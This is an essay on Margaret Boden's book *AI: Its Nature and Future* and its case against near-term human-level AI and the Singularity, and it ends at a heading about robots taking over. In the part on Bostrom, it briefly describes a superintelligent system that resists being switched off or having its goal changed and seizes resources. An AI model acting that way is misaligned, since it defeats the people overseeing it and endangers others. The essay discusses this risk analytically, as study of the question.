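# Margaret Boden's "AI: Its Nature and Future" and its skepticism about the Singularity

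## The book and the Singularity forecasts it answers

*AI: Its Nature and Future* is a survey of artificial intelligence by the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, published by Oxford University Press in June 2016 as a 202-page hardback. Boden thinks computers could in principle match human intelligence but probably won't in practice. She therefore sees no reason to expect the Singularity, the proposed point at which machines become more intelligent than humans and then keep improving themselves. She calls people who expect it Singularity believers and those who don't, including herself, Singularity skeptics.

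Boden (1936–2025) came to AI from the study of minds. She studied medical sciences at Cambridge, intending to become a psychiatrist, and then philosophy. She taught philosophy at Birmingham for three years before going to Harvard to study psychology. According to the University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2025), she joined Sussex as a philosophy lecturer in 1965, played a central role in setting up its Cognitive Studies Programme in the early 1970s, and became founding dean of the school that grew out of it. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence calls the programme the world's first in cognitive science, the field that joins psychology, philosophy, linguistics, neuroscience and computing in the study of the mind. Her earlier books include *The Creative Mind* (1990) and *Mind as Machine* (2006), a two-volume history of cognitive science. Boden said in *Thinking intelligently about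 artificial intelligence* (2018), a British Academy interview, that the history's 1,300 pages "captured my life's work".

The 2016 book condenses much of that history. Its further-reading list, which the publisher Hindawi reproduces, refers readers to *Mind as Machine* for a longer discussion of every topic except the Singularity and deep learning (training neural networks of many layers to find patterns in data at several levels).

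*AI: Its Nature and Future* has seven chapters. Boden starts with what AI is and the search for general intelligence, then covers language, creativity and emotion, then neural networks, then robots and artificial life. Chapter 6 is about whether any of this amounts to real intelligence, and chapter 7 is about the Singularity. In 2018 Oxford reissued the book in its Very Short Introductions series as *Artificial Intelligence*. The British Academy presented the paperback as a new book, but Oxford's catalogue describes it as "First published in hardback as AI: Its nature and future", and the seven chapters have the same titles. The Polish translation lists Boden's copyright dates as 2016 and 2018, so she may have made small revisions, but she is unlikely to have changed the argument.

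### AI as the design of virtual machines

Boden says AI has two aims (p. 2 of the hardback). The technological aim is to get useful things done with computers, even by methods that minds don't use. The scientific aim is to answer questions about humans and other living things using AI's concepts and models. Most researchers pursue only one of the two. Boden's own work is on the scientific side, which affects what she counts as progress. A program that plays brilliant chess by a method no human could follow is a technological success, but a psychologist may learn very little from it.

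Boden sorts AI methods into five types (pp. 6–7). In classical, or symbolic, AI, programs follow explicit rules for handling symbols. Artificial neural networks link many simple units and learn by adjusting the strength of the links. In evolutionary programming, programs vary at random and the better ones survive into the next round. Cellular automata are grids of cells, each of which changes state according to the states of its neighbours. Dynamical systems describe behaviour as continuous change over time, usually with differential equations. Each type suits some jobs and not others. Symbolic AI, for instance, is good at planning and reasoning, and neural networks are good at recognising patterns. Boden thinks a full account of the mind will need all five types and probably more.

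The idea of a virtual machine unites the five (pp. 3–5). A virtual machine is the information-processing system that a program or a brain implements, as distinct from the hardware. People using a word processor work with words and paragraphs, but they would find no paragraphs if they opened up the computer. A neural network processes information in parallel but usually runs on a computer that works one step at a time. Boden insists that virtual machines are still real because they make things happen. Programmers looking for a fault usually check the virtual machine and only rarely the circuits. On this view, the mind is a virtual machine, or a set of them running together, and the brain is the hardware.

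Most of Boden's position on the Singularity follows from the idea that the mind is a virtual machine. If it is, other hardware could in principle run it too, so human-level AI is possible. But somebody would still have to design that virtual machine, and a faster computer would only run it better. "We need powerful ideas, not just powerful hardware", Boden said in *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness*, an Oxford University Press interview from the month the book was published.

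### Whether it would be real intelligence

Boden treats separately the questions of whether human-level AI is possible in principle, whether anyone is likely to build it, and whether a machine that performed at human level would really be intelligent. She thinks human-level AI is possible in principle but unlikely to be built. In chapter 6, she says no one knows whether such a machine would really be intelligent.

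Boden's point is that nobody has a settled account of the concepts involved, not that the evidence has yet to come in. Consciousness is the clearest case. She separates functional consciousness, such as attending to something or ignoring it, from phenomenal consciousness, the felt experience of tasting sugar or smelling perfume. Researchers have already modelled some of the functional kind. Her example is LIDA, a partly built system based on a psychological theory of attention and awareness. On phenomenal consciousness, she told Oxford University Press that people who can't say what experience is, or how it arises in human minds, are in no position to assert or deny that computers have it.

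The most definite argument in the chapter is about metabolism (pp. 143–145). It runs as follows:

1. Only a living thing can have a mind.
2. Only a thing that metabolises is alive.
3. Computers can model metabolism but cannot have it.
4. So no AI system has a mind, and none is really intelligent, however well it performs.

The argument is valid, so the question is whether its premises are true. In the second and third premises, metabolism means the use of chemical substances and energy to build an organism's body and keep it going. Boden accepts that information processing can capture the other usual marks of life, including self-organisation, adaptation, reproduction and evolution, and that a computer could therefore have them in the full sense. Metabolism is the exception because it is physical by definition, so a computer that simulates digestion does not digest anything. Robots take in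 energy, and some store and replenish it, but Boden does not count this as metabolism because charging a battery is very different from the interlocking chemical cycles by which a body makes and repairs its own tissue. That seems right, though it limits the conclusion to computers and robots of roughly the present kind. If chemists built an artificial organism that did metabolise, the third premise would not apply to it.

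The first premise, that mind requires life, is the weak one, and Boden does not assert it. She notes that many people take it for granted but rarely give a reason. Her first chapter gives a reason to doubt it. If a mind is a virtual machine, and different kinds of hardware can run the same virtual machine, then anyone who accepts the premise has to explain why this virtual machine counts as a mind only when its hardware is alive. So she concludes only that if mind requires life, AI will never be truly intelligent.

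Even a proof of the first premise would not refute the Singularity forecasts, because they are about what machines will do. If a system designs a better chip, the chip is better whether or not the system understands anything.

### The case for the Singularity

The idea of the Singularity goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave humans far behind.

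The definition implies that the machine designs better than we do, but not that it can design something better than itself. The natural way to fill this gap is to point out that if humans had built a machine cleverer than they are, designers evidently can outdo themselves, and a better designer should be better at that too. The argument is then strong, provided that the first such machine exists and that each improvement isn't much harder to make than the last.

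Good attached two statements to the argument that later writers have not always kept. He called the machine the last invention humanity need ever make, *provided that* it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) quotes the passage but stops just before the proviso. Good also wrote that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. That is very close to Boden's own view of what AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human ability across the whole range of tasks) would take, but the two differ over how soon such understanding might come. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, which was wrong.

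The word "Singularity" got its present sense largely from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it might come: a superhumanly intelligent computer, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, a very close link between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend on hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades, and Vinge based his dates mostly on that trend. He used an analogy with evolution to suggest how fast change would then come. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, because they can try things out in their heads instead of in the world. Vinge argued that minds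 able to run such trials much faster still would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left other animals.

Though called a believer, Vinge was not certain that the Singularity would happen. "Well, maybe it won't happen at all", he wrote. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants had put computers ten to forty years from the raw power of a brain, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people supposed, in which case the machines of the day might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of design, and there would be no runaway. But he had no doubt that a Singularity could not be prevented if it was possible at all, because he thought competition between countries and companies guaranteed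 that somebody would bring it about.

Kurzweil, an American inventor, turned the trend into a general law. He argued that information technology improves exponentially, and that people consistently misjudge it because they project the recent pace forward in a straight line. His best example is the human genome. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and they expected the whole to take a century. But if the yearly output doubles every year, the work is finished in the fourteenth year. Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to the resolution of brain scans and to computing power per dollar, which he said doubled about every year. He expected cheap computing to provide the hardware for human-level intelligence by around 2020, even in a personal computer. Brain scanning would provide the software by the mid-2020s by showing how the brain's several hundred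 regions work. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test, in which it must be indistinguishable from a person in conversation, by the end of the 2020s.

Kurzweil puts the Singularity itself later, in 2045. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he reached that date mostly by extending the hardware trend, along with a guess at how much computation it would take to disrupt society on a large scale. He has not moved either date. He repeated both in 2017, according to Galeon and Reedy's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (2017). When Science Friday interviewed him about his 2024 sequel, he kept 2045 and said that AI would probably pass the Turing test before 2029.

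Boden's account of these forecasts (pp. 147–153) is close enough on the date for AGI, which she gives as 2030 and Kurzweil as 2029. She makes a more serious mistake about Moore's Law, which she describes as a yearly doubling of the computing power that a dollar buys. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he slowed the forecast to every two years. The yearly doubling per dollar is Kurzweil's own claim, and he says it held through relays, separate transistors and integrated circuits. A skeptic who answers Moore by showing that chips can't shrink forever therefore still has to answer Kurzweil.

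Boden also shortens Kurzweil's statement that the merger of people and technology would produce a world "that is still human but that transcends our biological roots". She leaves out the part about the world still being human, so a reader could easily think he is forecasting the replacement of humanity, although he insists at some length that the future civilisation will be human. Kurzweil's Singularity is this merger, which he expects about sixteen years after AGI, while Good and Vinge forecast a runaway growth in machine intelligence that starts more or less as soon as machines surpass people. A person could reasonably accept one of these forecasts and reject the other.

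The most careful version of the argument is in *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who avoids the word "singularity" as too muddled to be useful. In his account, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the skilled effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. Human engineers supply the effort at first. Once the system supplies most of it, the effort rises with the system's intelligence, so growth is exponential if recalcitrance stays constant and linear if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence. The explosion Good predicted without conditions is therefore one of several possible outcomes, and which one occurs is an empirical question.

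Bostrom also explains why such a system might be dangerous without being hostile. He argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine need not care about people. Most goals also call for the same intermediate steps. A system that exists to make paperclips will make more of them if nobody switches it off or changes its goal, and if it controls more energy and raw material. People would be in danger because they were in the way or were made of atoms the system could use.

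Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Kurzweil's dates. He cited surveys in which the median expert gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075, and he thought the experts gave too little probability to later dates. He argues about what would follow if someone built such a machine, whether in this century or later. Boden's claim that nobody is likely to build one makes his scenario less probable, but it doesn't address his reasoning about the consequences.

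## Boden's case against near-term human-level AI

Boden sets out the skeptics' case in chapter 7 (pp. 153–155), but most of her evidence for it is in earlier chapters. Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. Artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI), meaning AI that surpasses humans across the board, can only come after AGI.
2. AGI needs a human sense of what is relevant, social and emotional intelligence, and the ability to combine vision, language, learning and much else as a task requires.
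3. Nobody can build these things without a good theory of how minds work.
4. More computing power and more data won't supply that theory.
5. The money for the work is unlikely to come.
6. So AGI is unlikely in practice, and without it there will be no ASI and no Singularity.

The first premise is true by definition, since a machine that beats people at everything also matches them at everything. But the Singularity may not need such a machine. Good's argument depends on one skill, designing machines, and a system that was excellent at AI research but poor at conversation could still start an intelligence explosion. Boden (2015) wrote, "No AGI means no Singularity", in *Human-level AI*, the abstract of a public lecture at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. That follows only if no machine could get very good at designing AI without most of the rest of human intelligence,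 which is plausible but not obvious.

The fifth premise is about incentives. Boden told Oxford University Press that human-level AI was "too difficult, and also too expensive", and that most researchers had given up on it and turned to specialised tasks. This was a fair description of most of the field, but some people were already willing to pay for general intelligence. In 2014 Google had bought DeepMind, a London company openly trying to build it, and in December 2015 OpenAI's founders had announced a billion dollars in pledges.

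That leaves the second, third and fourth premises to do most of the work.

### Relevance and the frame problem

The frame problem got its name in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in logic so that a robot could work out what to do. A rule might state that if the robot pushes a box to the window, the box will be at the window. A program that reasons only from stated facts can't conclude from this rule that the box will still be red or that the door will still be shut. Stating everything that stays the same is impractical, because with 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts about the room, a programmer might have to write 100,000 statements, each saying that a certain action doesn't change a certain fact.

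Logicians had found good ways around this narrow version by the 1990s. Boden defines the frame problem more broadly, as arising whenever a machine misses an implication because people assumed it without stating it (pp. 43–44). One of her illustrations is an old puzzle in which a monkey has to use a box to reach some bananas. Whoever sets the puzzle assumes that nothing outside the picture matters, for example that there is no rope that would bring something down on the monkey when the box moved. People share this assumption without noticing it.

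Boden's favourite example is a question about picking blackberries. A man of 20 can pick 10 pounds in an hour, and a woman of 18 can pick 8. How many will they pick if they go together? The sum is 18, but hardly anyone who thinks about the two people would bet on it. They might show off to each other and pick more, but more likely they will take an interest in each other and pick much less. To see this, you have to realise, without being told, that what you know about young men and women is relevant. You also have to know who is asking, because in a school arithmetic test the right answer is 18.

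Boden allows that a program can avoid the problem if it knows every consequence of every possible action. That is possible in some technical fields but not in everyday life, where the difficulty is selecting which facts to use. A machine could store every relevant fact about courtship and still not recognize that a question about fruit calls for them.

In language, the same difficulty appears as relevance (pp. 65–67). Boden's main example is WATSON, the IBM program that beat two champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. One clue asked for two of Jesus's disciples whose names are both top-ten baby names and end in the same letter. WATSON got the answer, Matthew and Andrew, at once. So did the human champion, but he had first thought of James and Judas. He rejected that pair because he didn't think Judas was a popular baby name, "for some reason", which Boden says WATSON couldn't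 have done.

The champion's joke depends on a great deal of shared culture, but the example is odd evidence about what machines can achieve, because WATSON was right. It could reject Judas by checking a list of popular names, without any information about why parents avoid the name. The example shows a difference in method, which matters much more to Boden's scientific aim than to a forecast of what machines will do.

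A clue that WATSON got wrong is a better example of Boden's point about relevance. WATSON had to say what was unusual about a certain gymnast, and it worked out that the answer involved his leg but not that the leg was missing. The programmers could then flag the word "missing" as important, but Boden expects similar mistakes because nobody can flag every word that might matter in every context. She leaves open whether machines fail to judge relevance only because it is so complicated or because it is rooted in a specifically human way of life. The second explanation might make AGI impossible, rather than just hard, for anything that doesn't live as people do.

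Boden also used the blackberry example in her 2015 lecture, with pickers who managed 30 and 20 pounds a day. Calum Chace, a writer on AI, reported the following month that she added a joke her young granddaughter liked to tell: "What do you call two robbers in an underwear shop? A pair of nickers." (To nick is British slang for to steal, and knickers are underpants.) The girl enjoyed adults' mock-shocked laughter but didn't understand the joke, and Boden said an AI system couldn't understand it either.

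Some of the audience weren't convinced, and Chace describes a vigorous debate. They had a point, at least about the joke. In the 1990s Kim Binsted and Graeme Ritchie had written a program, JAPE, that made up riddles of this form, such as "What do you call a murderer with fibre? A cereal killer." JAPE didn't understand why anyone would laugh. Neither did the granddaughter, but nobody doubts that she would come to understand. She would learn by hearing more jokes and meeting more people, without anyone giving her a theory of humour.

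### Vision, emotion and creativity

The lecture's abstract lists two obstacles besides relevance. One is the lack of a semantic web, a version of the Web in which pages carry labels that programs can use to interpret the contents. The other is computer vision, and Boden argues in the book that computers don't understand images as people do (pp. 39–42). Naming the main object in a photograph is only a small part of seeing. People looking at a street see solid things at various distances, some partly hidden behind others, and have a fair idea of what will happen next.

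According to Chace, Boden told the Cambridge audience that computers could recognise animal faces only from the front. Several people objected that Google's and Facebook's systems could by then do it from any angle. This was a detail, since a system that can label a cat from behind may still understand little of the scene. But the exchange shows a risk in arguing from a list of current failures, which has to be revised constantly and supports a forecast only if there's some reason to think the remaining failures are harder to overcome than the earlier ones.

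Boden treats emotion as partly feeling and partly scheduling, and AI can model the scheduling. Any creature with several motives and limited means has to decide what to do first. Her example is MINDER (pp. 75–77), a program from Aaron Sloman's research group that simulates a nursemaid in charge of several babies. The nursemaid has to feed the babies, keep them from falling into ditches and rescue any that fall in. Each baby moves independently and unpredictably, and she has only two hands and can be in only one place at a time.

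Boden told Oxford University Press that MINDER sorts these demands by whether they are urgent, whether they are necessary, and whether they can be resumed after an interruption. Suppose the nursemaid is feeding one baby when another crawls towards a ditch. The feeding is necessary, but she can return to it, so she should stop and rescue the second baby. If a third baby then starts to cry, she should notice but carry on with the rescue. A person in her position would feel anxious, and on Boden's account much of the function of anxiety is to interrupt and reorder goals in this way.

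So an AGI would need emotional intelligence, in this functional sense, to manage its own affairs as well as to get on with people. Boden thought most AI models of emotion were shallow because their builders hadn't seen how complex the job was, and that the few researchers who had seen it couldn't yet build a complete model. I think any system with many goals does need such scheduling, but it may not have to work as human emotion does. Operating systems have interrupted and reordered tasks by priority since the 1960s, and their programmers didn't need a theory of emotion to write them.

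On creativity, Boden draws on her own earlier theory (pp. 67–72). An idea is creative if it is new, surprising and valuable, and people reach such ideas in three ways:

- **Combinational creativity** puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as when someone compares the heart to a pump.
- **Exploratory creativity** works within an accepted style, such as a school of painting or a branch of chemistry, and finds new things that its rules allow.
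- **Transformational creativity** changes one or more of the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before.

Boden argues that combining ideas is harder for a computer than many people would guess, and transforming a style is easier. A computer can combine ideas indefinitely, but almost all the results will be worthless, and it lacks the sense of relevance needed to pick out the good ones. Exploring a style suits computers better, provided someone can state its rules clearly enough, as the painter Harold Cohen did for AARON, a program that made drawings and later coloured them. Evolutionary programs can also transform a style by making random changes to their own rules.

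In all three cases, the difficulty is judging which results are valuable. A program that changes its rules at random needs some way of deciding which changes to keep, so either a person chooses among the results or a programmer defines in advance what counts as good. Boden correctly concludes that the standards come from humans, but human artists also get most of their standards from other humans. The ability to revise those standards and persuade others to accept the revision would set people apart, but her examples don't show that a machine could never learn to do that.

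### Deep learning and the Atari games

When Boden was writing, deep learning was the main reason people gave for thinking that AGI might be closer than it looked. She accepts that it works (pp. 49–51, 79, 88–90). A network with many layers can find edges in an image, then shapes made of edges, then faces made of shapes, without being told what to look for. But she doesn't regard it as the theoretical advance that AGI needs. In a University of Sussex interview, *It is "sheer fantasy" to think AI will ever match an intelligent human* (Bealing, 2018), she called the current advances "technical rather than theoretical". She said that researchers had only recently got enough computing power to exploit ideas from the 1980s, and that many of the problems of the 1950s and 1960s were still unsolved.

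The book's leading example is DQN (deep Q-network), a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari 2600 games. DQN received the screen pixels, the score and the list of possible moves. For each move, its network estimated how many points would follow. After a move, the learning rule adjusted the estimate towards the points gained plus the network's best estimate for the next position. The program also stored past moments of play and trained on random samples of them. DeepMind compared this "experience replay" to the brain's hippocampus reactivating recent experiences during rest. Boden quotes the company's report of a "severe deterioration" in performance without replay.

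Boden says that DQN beat people at 22 of the games. That is right if "people" means the one professional games tester in DeepMind's 2015 *Nature* paper. But the paper's standard for human-level play is a different one, and the book doesn't make the difference clear. The researchers scored each game as

100 × (DQN's score − random score) ÷ (tester's score − random score),

so that random play gets 0 and the tester gets 100. They counted DQN as playing at human level if it got more than 75, which it did in 29 games. In other words, "human level" here includes games that the human won. As Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, put it, DQN performed at more than 75 percent of the professional's level in more than half the games. The figure is a proportion of the tester's advantage over random play, so it has nothing to do with the share of games won.

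DQN's scores also varied enormously around the average. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists 2,539 percent at Video Pinball, 102 percent at Freeway, 79 percent at Ice Hockey and 7 percent at Asteroids. Freeway therefore counts as a win over the human, and Ice Hockey counts as human-level play even though the program lost. The paper also tested DQN from positions that human players had reached, instead of from near the usual start. Its score at Asterix fell from 70 percent to slightly below that of random play, although its score at Assault rose from 246 percent to 685. In at least some games, then, DQN had learned a good routine without learning the game very well.

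The tester's score is also a low standard. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that it comes from someone who has played the game for two hours. Later programs have averaged more than 10,000 percent on this measure but still fallen well short of human world records.

These details mostly support Boden's case. DeepMind used one design for all 49 games but trained a separate network on each, so no single network could play them all, let alone use what it had learned at Boxing to get better at Ice Hockey. This falls far short of combining abilities as a task requires. But Kumaran and Hassabis report that DQN learned by itself one of the best strategies in Breakout, digging a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. DeepMind didn't have to supply a theory of Breakout, because DQN worked out the strategy from a way of learning and a score.

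### Copying a brain instead

Copying a brain could be a way around the lack of a theory of the mind. Whole-brain emulation would simulate a brain's neurons and their connections in a computer, and Kurzweil expected brain scanning to provide the software for human-level AI in roughly this way. Boden expects emulation to fail as a route to understanding intelligence, and cites the example of a worm about a millimetre long as evidence (pp. 155–158).

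*Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Thirty years later, they still couldn't say what the network computes. The map shows which neurons connect, but it generally doesn't show how strong a connection is, or even whether a signal makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Boden sees the mind as a virtual machine, so her deeper objection is that even someone with a perfect map of a brain would need psychology to say what its activity was for.

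I find this convincing about understanding, but weaker as an argument against AGI, because a copy can work without being understood. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that emulation requires knowing how the brain's small parts behave, but not how thought arises from them. An accurate enough copy would think, though its makers might not understand how. The worm still poses a more practical problem for this plan. If the map leaves out the strength of the connections and the direction of their effects, copying it won't reproduce the brain.

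### Does AGI need a theory of the mind?

The difference between understanding a thing and making it work also matters to the rest of the argument. The third premise, that nobody can build AGI without a good theory of how minds work, fits poorly with Boden's remark that AI often succeeds by methods unlike the mind's (p. 2). Her scientific aim requires such a theory, but the technological aim may not, so the premise needs a separate argument.

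Boden could reply that relevance is a special case. A chess program only has to win, but a machine in a conversation has to match human judgment, because what counts as relevant depends on what people care about, and it has no score to learn from. I think this is the best defence of the premise. But matching people's judgments doesn't require matching the process that produces them, and whether a machine could learn from something other than a score is an empirical question. Children acquire a sense of relevance from parents who have no theory of it. Evolution produced the human brain without any theory, although it took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals.

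A weaker premise, that builders of AGI may need a good theory of *learning*, would be easier to defend. DQN's dependence on experience replay suggests that such ideas matter. But this premise would be much less reassuring to a skeptic, because a theory of learning might be far simpler than a theory of everything a mind learns.

The book also contains an awkward precedent (pp. 92–94). In the 1950s and 1960s Frank Rosenblatt and others built simple neural networks called perceptrons. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in *Perceptrons* (1969) that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections can't do some easy tasks. The standard example is a unit that should fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The unit adds up the weights of the active inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. Each weight must be greater than *t*, because either input alone should make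 the unit fire, and *t* can't be negative, because the unit must not fire when both inputs are off. But with both inputs on, the total is more than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the unit fires when it shouldn't.

The proof about the limits of single-layer perceptrons is correct, but adding a layer of units between input and output overcomes those limits. Minsky and Papert knew about multilayer networks but wrongly judged that they wouldn't scale up to anything useful. According to Boden, this judgment helped turn researchers and funders away from neural networks for years, until a revival in the 1980s. The networks that eventually succeeded used the training methods of that revival on far faster computers with far more data.

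This is the history behind Boden's remark that deep learning was technical rather than theoretical, and I think it counts against her fourth premise. More computing power made an old idea that had looked limited work, without supplying a theory, and in 2016 nobody knew how much further that idea would go. Kurzweil's exponential trend may be a good guide to when an existing idea will become practical, even though it is a poor guide to when someone will have a new one.

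Boden says that the skeptics have no knock-down argument and may turn out to be wrong (p. 154). She was usually firmer when speaking to the public. The lecture abstract says that AGI "isn't on the horizon" and may never be achieved, and Chace took the main message to be that anyone expecting it within a century would be disappointed. In the 2016 interview with Oxford University Press, she called the Singularity "nonsense" and raised the requirement for AGI from a good theory of how minds work to "a complete theoretical understanding of all aspects of human psychology". No engineer understands anything very complicated that completely, so if AGI did require it, she would almost certainly be right.

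In 2018 Boden told Bealing that she wouldn't be surprised if AI never became more intelligent than humans across the board, which is close to the book's position. But she also made a different and more confident prediction, calling it "sheer fantasy" that a machine could ever converse "in a rich and subtle way" about human concerns with an intelligent, educated person. That prediction is easier to prove wrong, because a machine might manage such a conversation and still fall short of people in other ways.

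## Boden's view of AI risk, and the book's reception

Boden considers the Singularity unlikely but still thinks people should worry about AI. She ends the book by calling visions of near-apocalypse illusory, but adds that they have helped alert people to real dangers (p. 169). Most of these dangers come from AI that existed in 2016 or that engineers could soon build, so they would remain even if her whole case against AGI were correct.

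### Optimizing the wrong thing

The most general danger is one Boden takes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley (p. 159). Russell argues that a system optimizing an objective that includes only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, they may hate the result.

For example, suppose a program has a budget of 100 to divide among ten public services. People value all ten equally, and the benefit from each is the square root of what the program spends on it, so extra money does less good where there is already plenty. But the designers score only six of the services. The program therefore maximizes

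√x₁ + √x₂ + … + √x₆, where x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ = 100.

Any money spent on the other four services could have raised the score if spent on the six, so the program gives the four nothing and spends 16.7 on each of the six. That scores 24.5, while spending 10 on every service would score only 19.0. But if we count all ten services, the even split is worth 31.6 and the program's plan is still worth 24.5. Compared with the even split, the program's plan raises the score by 29 percent but reduces the real benefit by 23 percent.

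Including the other four services isn't enough to fix this. If the designers give each a tenth of the weight of the others, the best plan spends only 0.17 on each.

The example depends on the services sharing a budget, because otherwise the program would gain nothing by cutting the four. But most real projects compete for money, time, energy or space. The damage also grows with the program's skill. A program that tried only small changes to the even split would do little harm, while a better one would cut the four services' funding to zero. Bostrom's indifferent superintelligence is the extreme case, but an ordinary budgeting program can make the same mistake.

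### False alarms and weapons

Boden also tells a Cold War story about a false alarm of nuclear attack. Several such alarms are on record. On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning radar in Greenland indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The radar was picking up echoes from the moon rising over Norway, which nobody had programmed the computer to account for. Officers at the North American air defence headquarters doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on high clouds as the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five.

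Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors could have waited for ground radar to confirm the attack, so the common claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war goes too far. But the record does support using such stories as a warning about machines. In both cases people used a fact that the warning system didn't have, and they saw for themselves that it was relevant, an ability Boden thinks AI lacks.

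This is also a good reason to worry about autonomous weapons. Boden welcomes robots that clear mines, but not weapons that choose their own targets, because nobody can then question the machine's judgment, as someone did by asking where Khrushchev was. She told the British Academy in 2018 that countries might show the restraint that the United States and the Soviet Union had shown with nuclear weapons. But she added that other groups, or even individuals, might want to use military AI.

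Boden also lists privacy and security among her concerns (pp. 158–163). AI makes it easy to draw conclusions from huge amounts of personal data, and every device that collects the data gives an intruder another way in. Google had applied for a patent on a toy, such as a teddy bear, with cameras in its eyes and microphones in its ears. A parent who bought one would have to trust whoever received the recordings.

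### Work and skill

Boden expects AI to threaten professional jobs as well as clerical ones. People often answer that the Industrial Revolution destroyed jobs but eventually created more, with better pay. In *AI hype prompts awareness of human side*, O’Connell (2017) reports Boden's reply that AI will create jobs too, but that they will probably be open only to relatively highly educated people. Boden also doubted that a universal basic income would solve the problem. She asked the British Academy's interviewer where the money would come from if the companies that owned the technology didn't pay all their taxes, and how people without work would lead satisfying lives.

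She was also concerned about training. She said in 2018 that machines could already search for legal precedents better than young lawyers in many cases. But young lawyers learn partly by doing such work. O'Connell describes her worry that professionals who start out relying on AI won't be able to deal with the problems it can't solve.

Later research supports the worry about young people better than it supports a general fear of unemployment. The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of American workers. It found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations showed no such fall. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard,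 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no measurable effect of chatbots on pay or hours. Both findings could be right, since an employer can hire fewer beginners without changing the pay or hours of existing staff. The data in both studies predate the much more capable AI agents of 2026.

Some evidence also points to a loss of skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the drop. But the doctors were experienced, so if the effect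 is real, Boden's concern about trainees was too narrow.

### Computer companions

Boden was especially uneasy about computers replacing human company, above all for the old and the young. In O'Connell's report, she imagines a robot nanny minding a child who is watching *Bambi* when Bambi's mother is shot. Programmers who knew the film could prepare a line for the robot, but "it is only a story" would mean nothing coming from a machine that didn't understand stories or grief. She later cited the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in support. Velcro City's *Cold equations in the care vacuum* quotes her recollection that he became very unpopular with his colleagues in 1976 for calling it "simply obscene" to use a computer where people need respect, understanding and love.

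The best-known test of this worry is Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, alleging that he had become emotionally dependent on one of its chatbots. Other families brought similar cases, and the company agreed to settle several of them in January 2026. It announced bankruptcy that October, according to Futurism. A settlement doesn't establish what caused a death, and companies go bankrupt for many reasons. But these parents say their children found the chatbots' comfort far too convincing, which is close to the opposite of Boden's fear in the *Bambi* problem that a child would find a machine's comfort empty.

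### Precautions

Boden describes what researchers did about AI's dangers between 2009 and 2015 (pp. 164–169), and she took part in some of it. In 2009 she was on a panel that the field's main professional association set up to discuss AI's long-term future. Its members were mostly skeptical about an intelligence explosion but wanted more research on how to check what complex systems will do. In 2010 she helped write a set of principles for robotics at a meeting organised by two British research councils. One principle is that people, not robots, are the responsible agents. Another is that nobody should design robots to deceive and exploit vulnerable users, which is roughly what the families suing Character.AI accuse the company of doing.

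In January 2015 Boden attended a conference in Puerto Rico organised by the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Bostrom, Russell and Vinge also attended. An open letter published that month called for research to make AI systems do what people want, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for such research.

Believers and skeptics could both support this research because, on a view Boden reports, precautions are worth taking even if the Singularity is very improbable. As with insurance, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster justifies spending up to a thousandth of the disaster's cost to prevent it. This argument holds only if the precautions work, and taken too far it would justify spending almost anything on almost any imaginable catastrophe. But much of the research would be useful even without a Singularity. For example, a better way of telling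 a machine what people value would also help with the ten public services.

### Whether robots could want to take over

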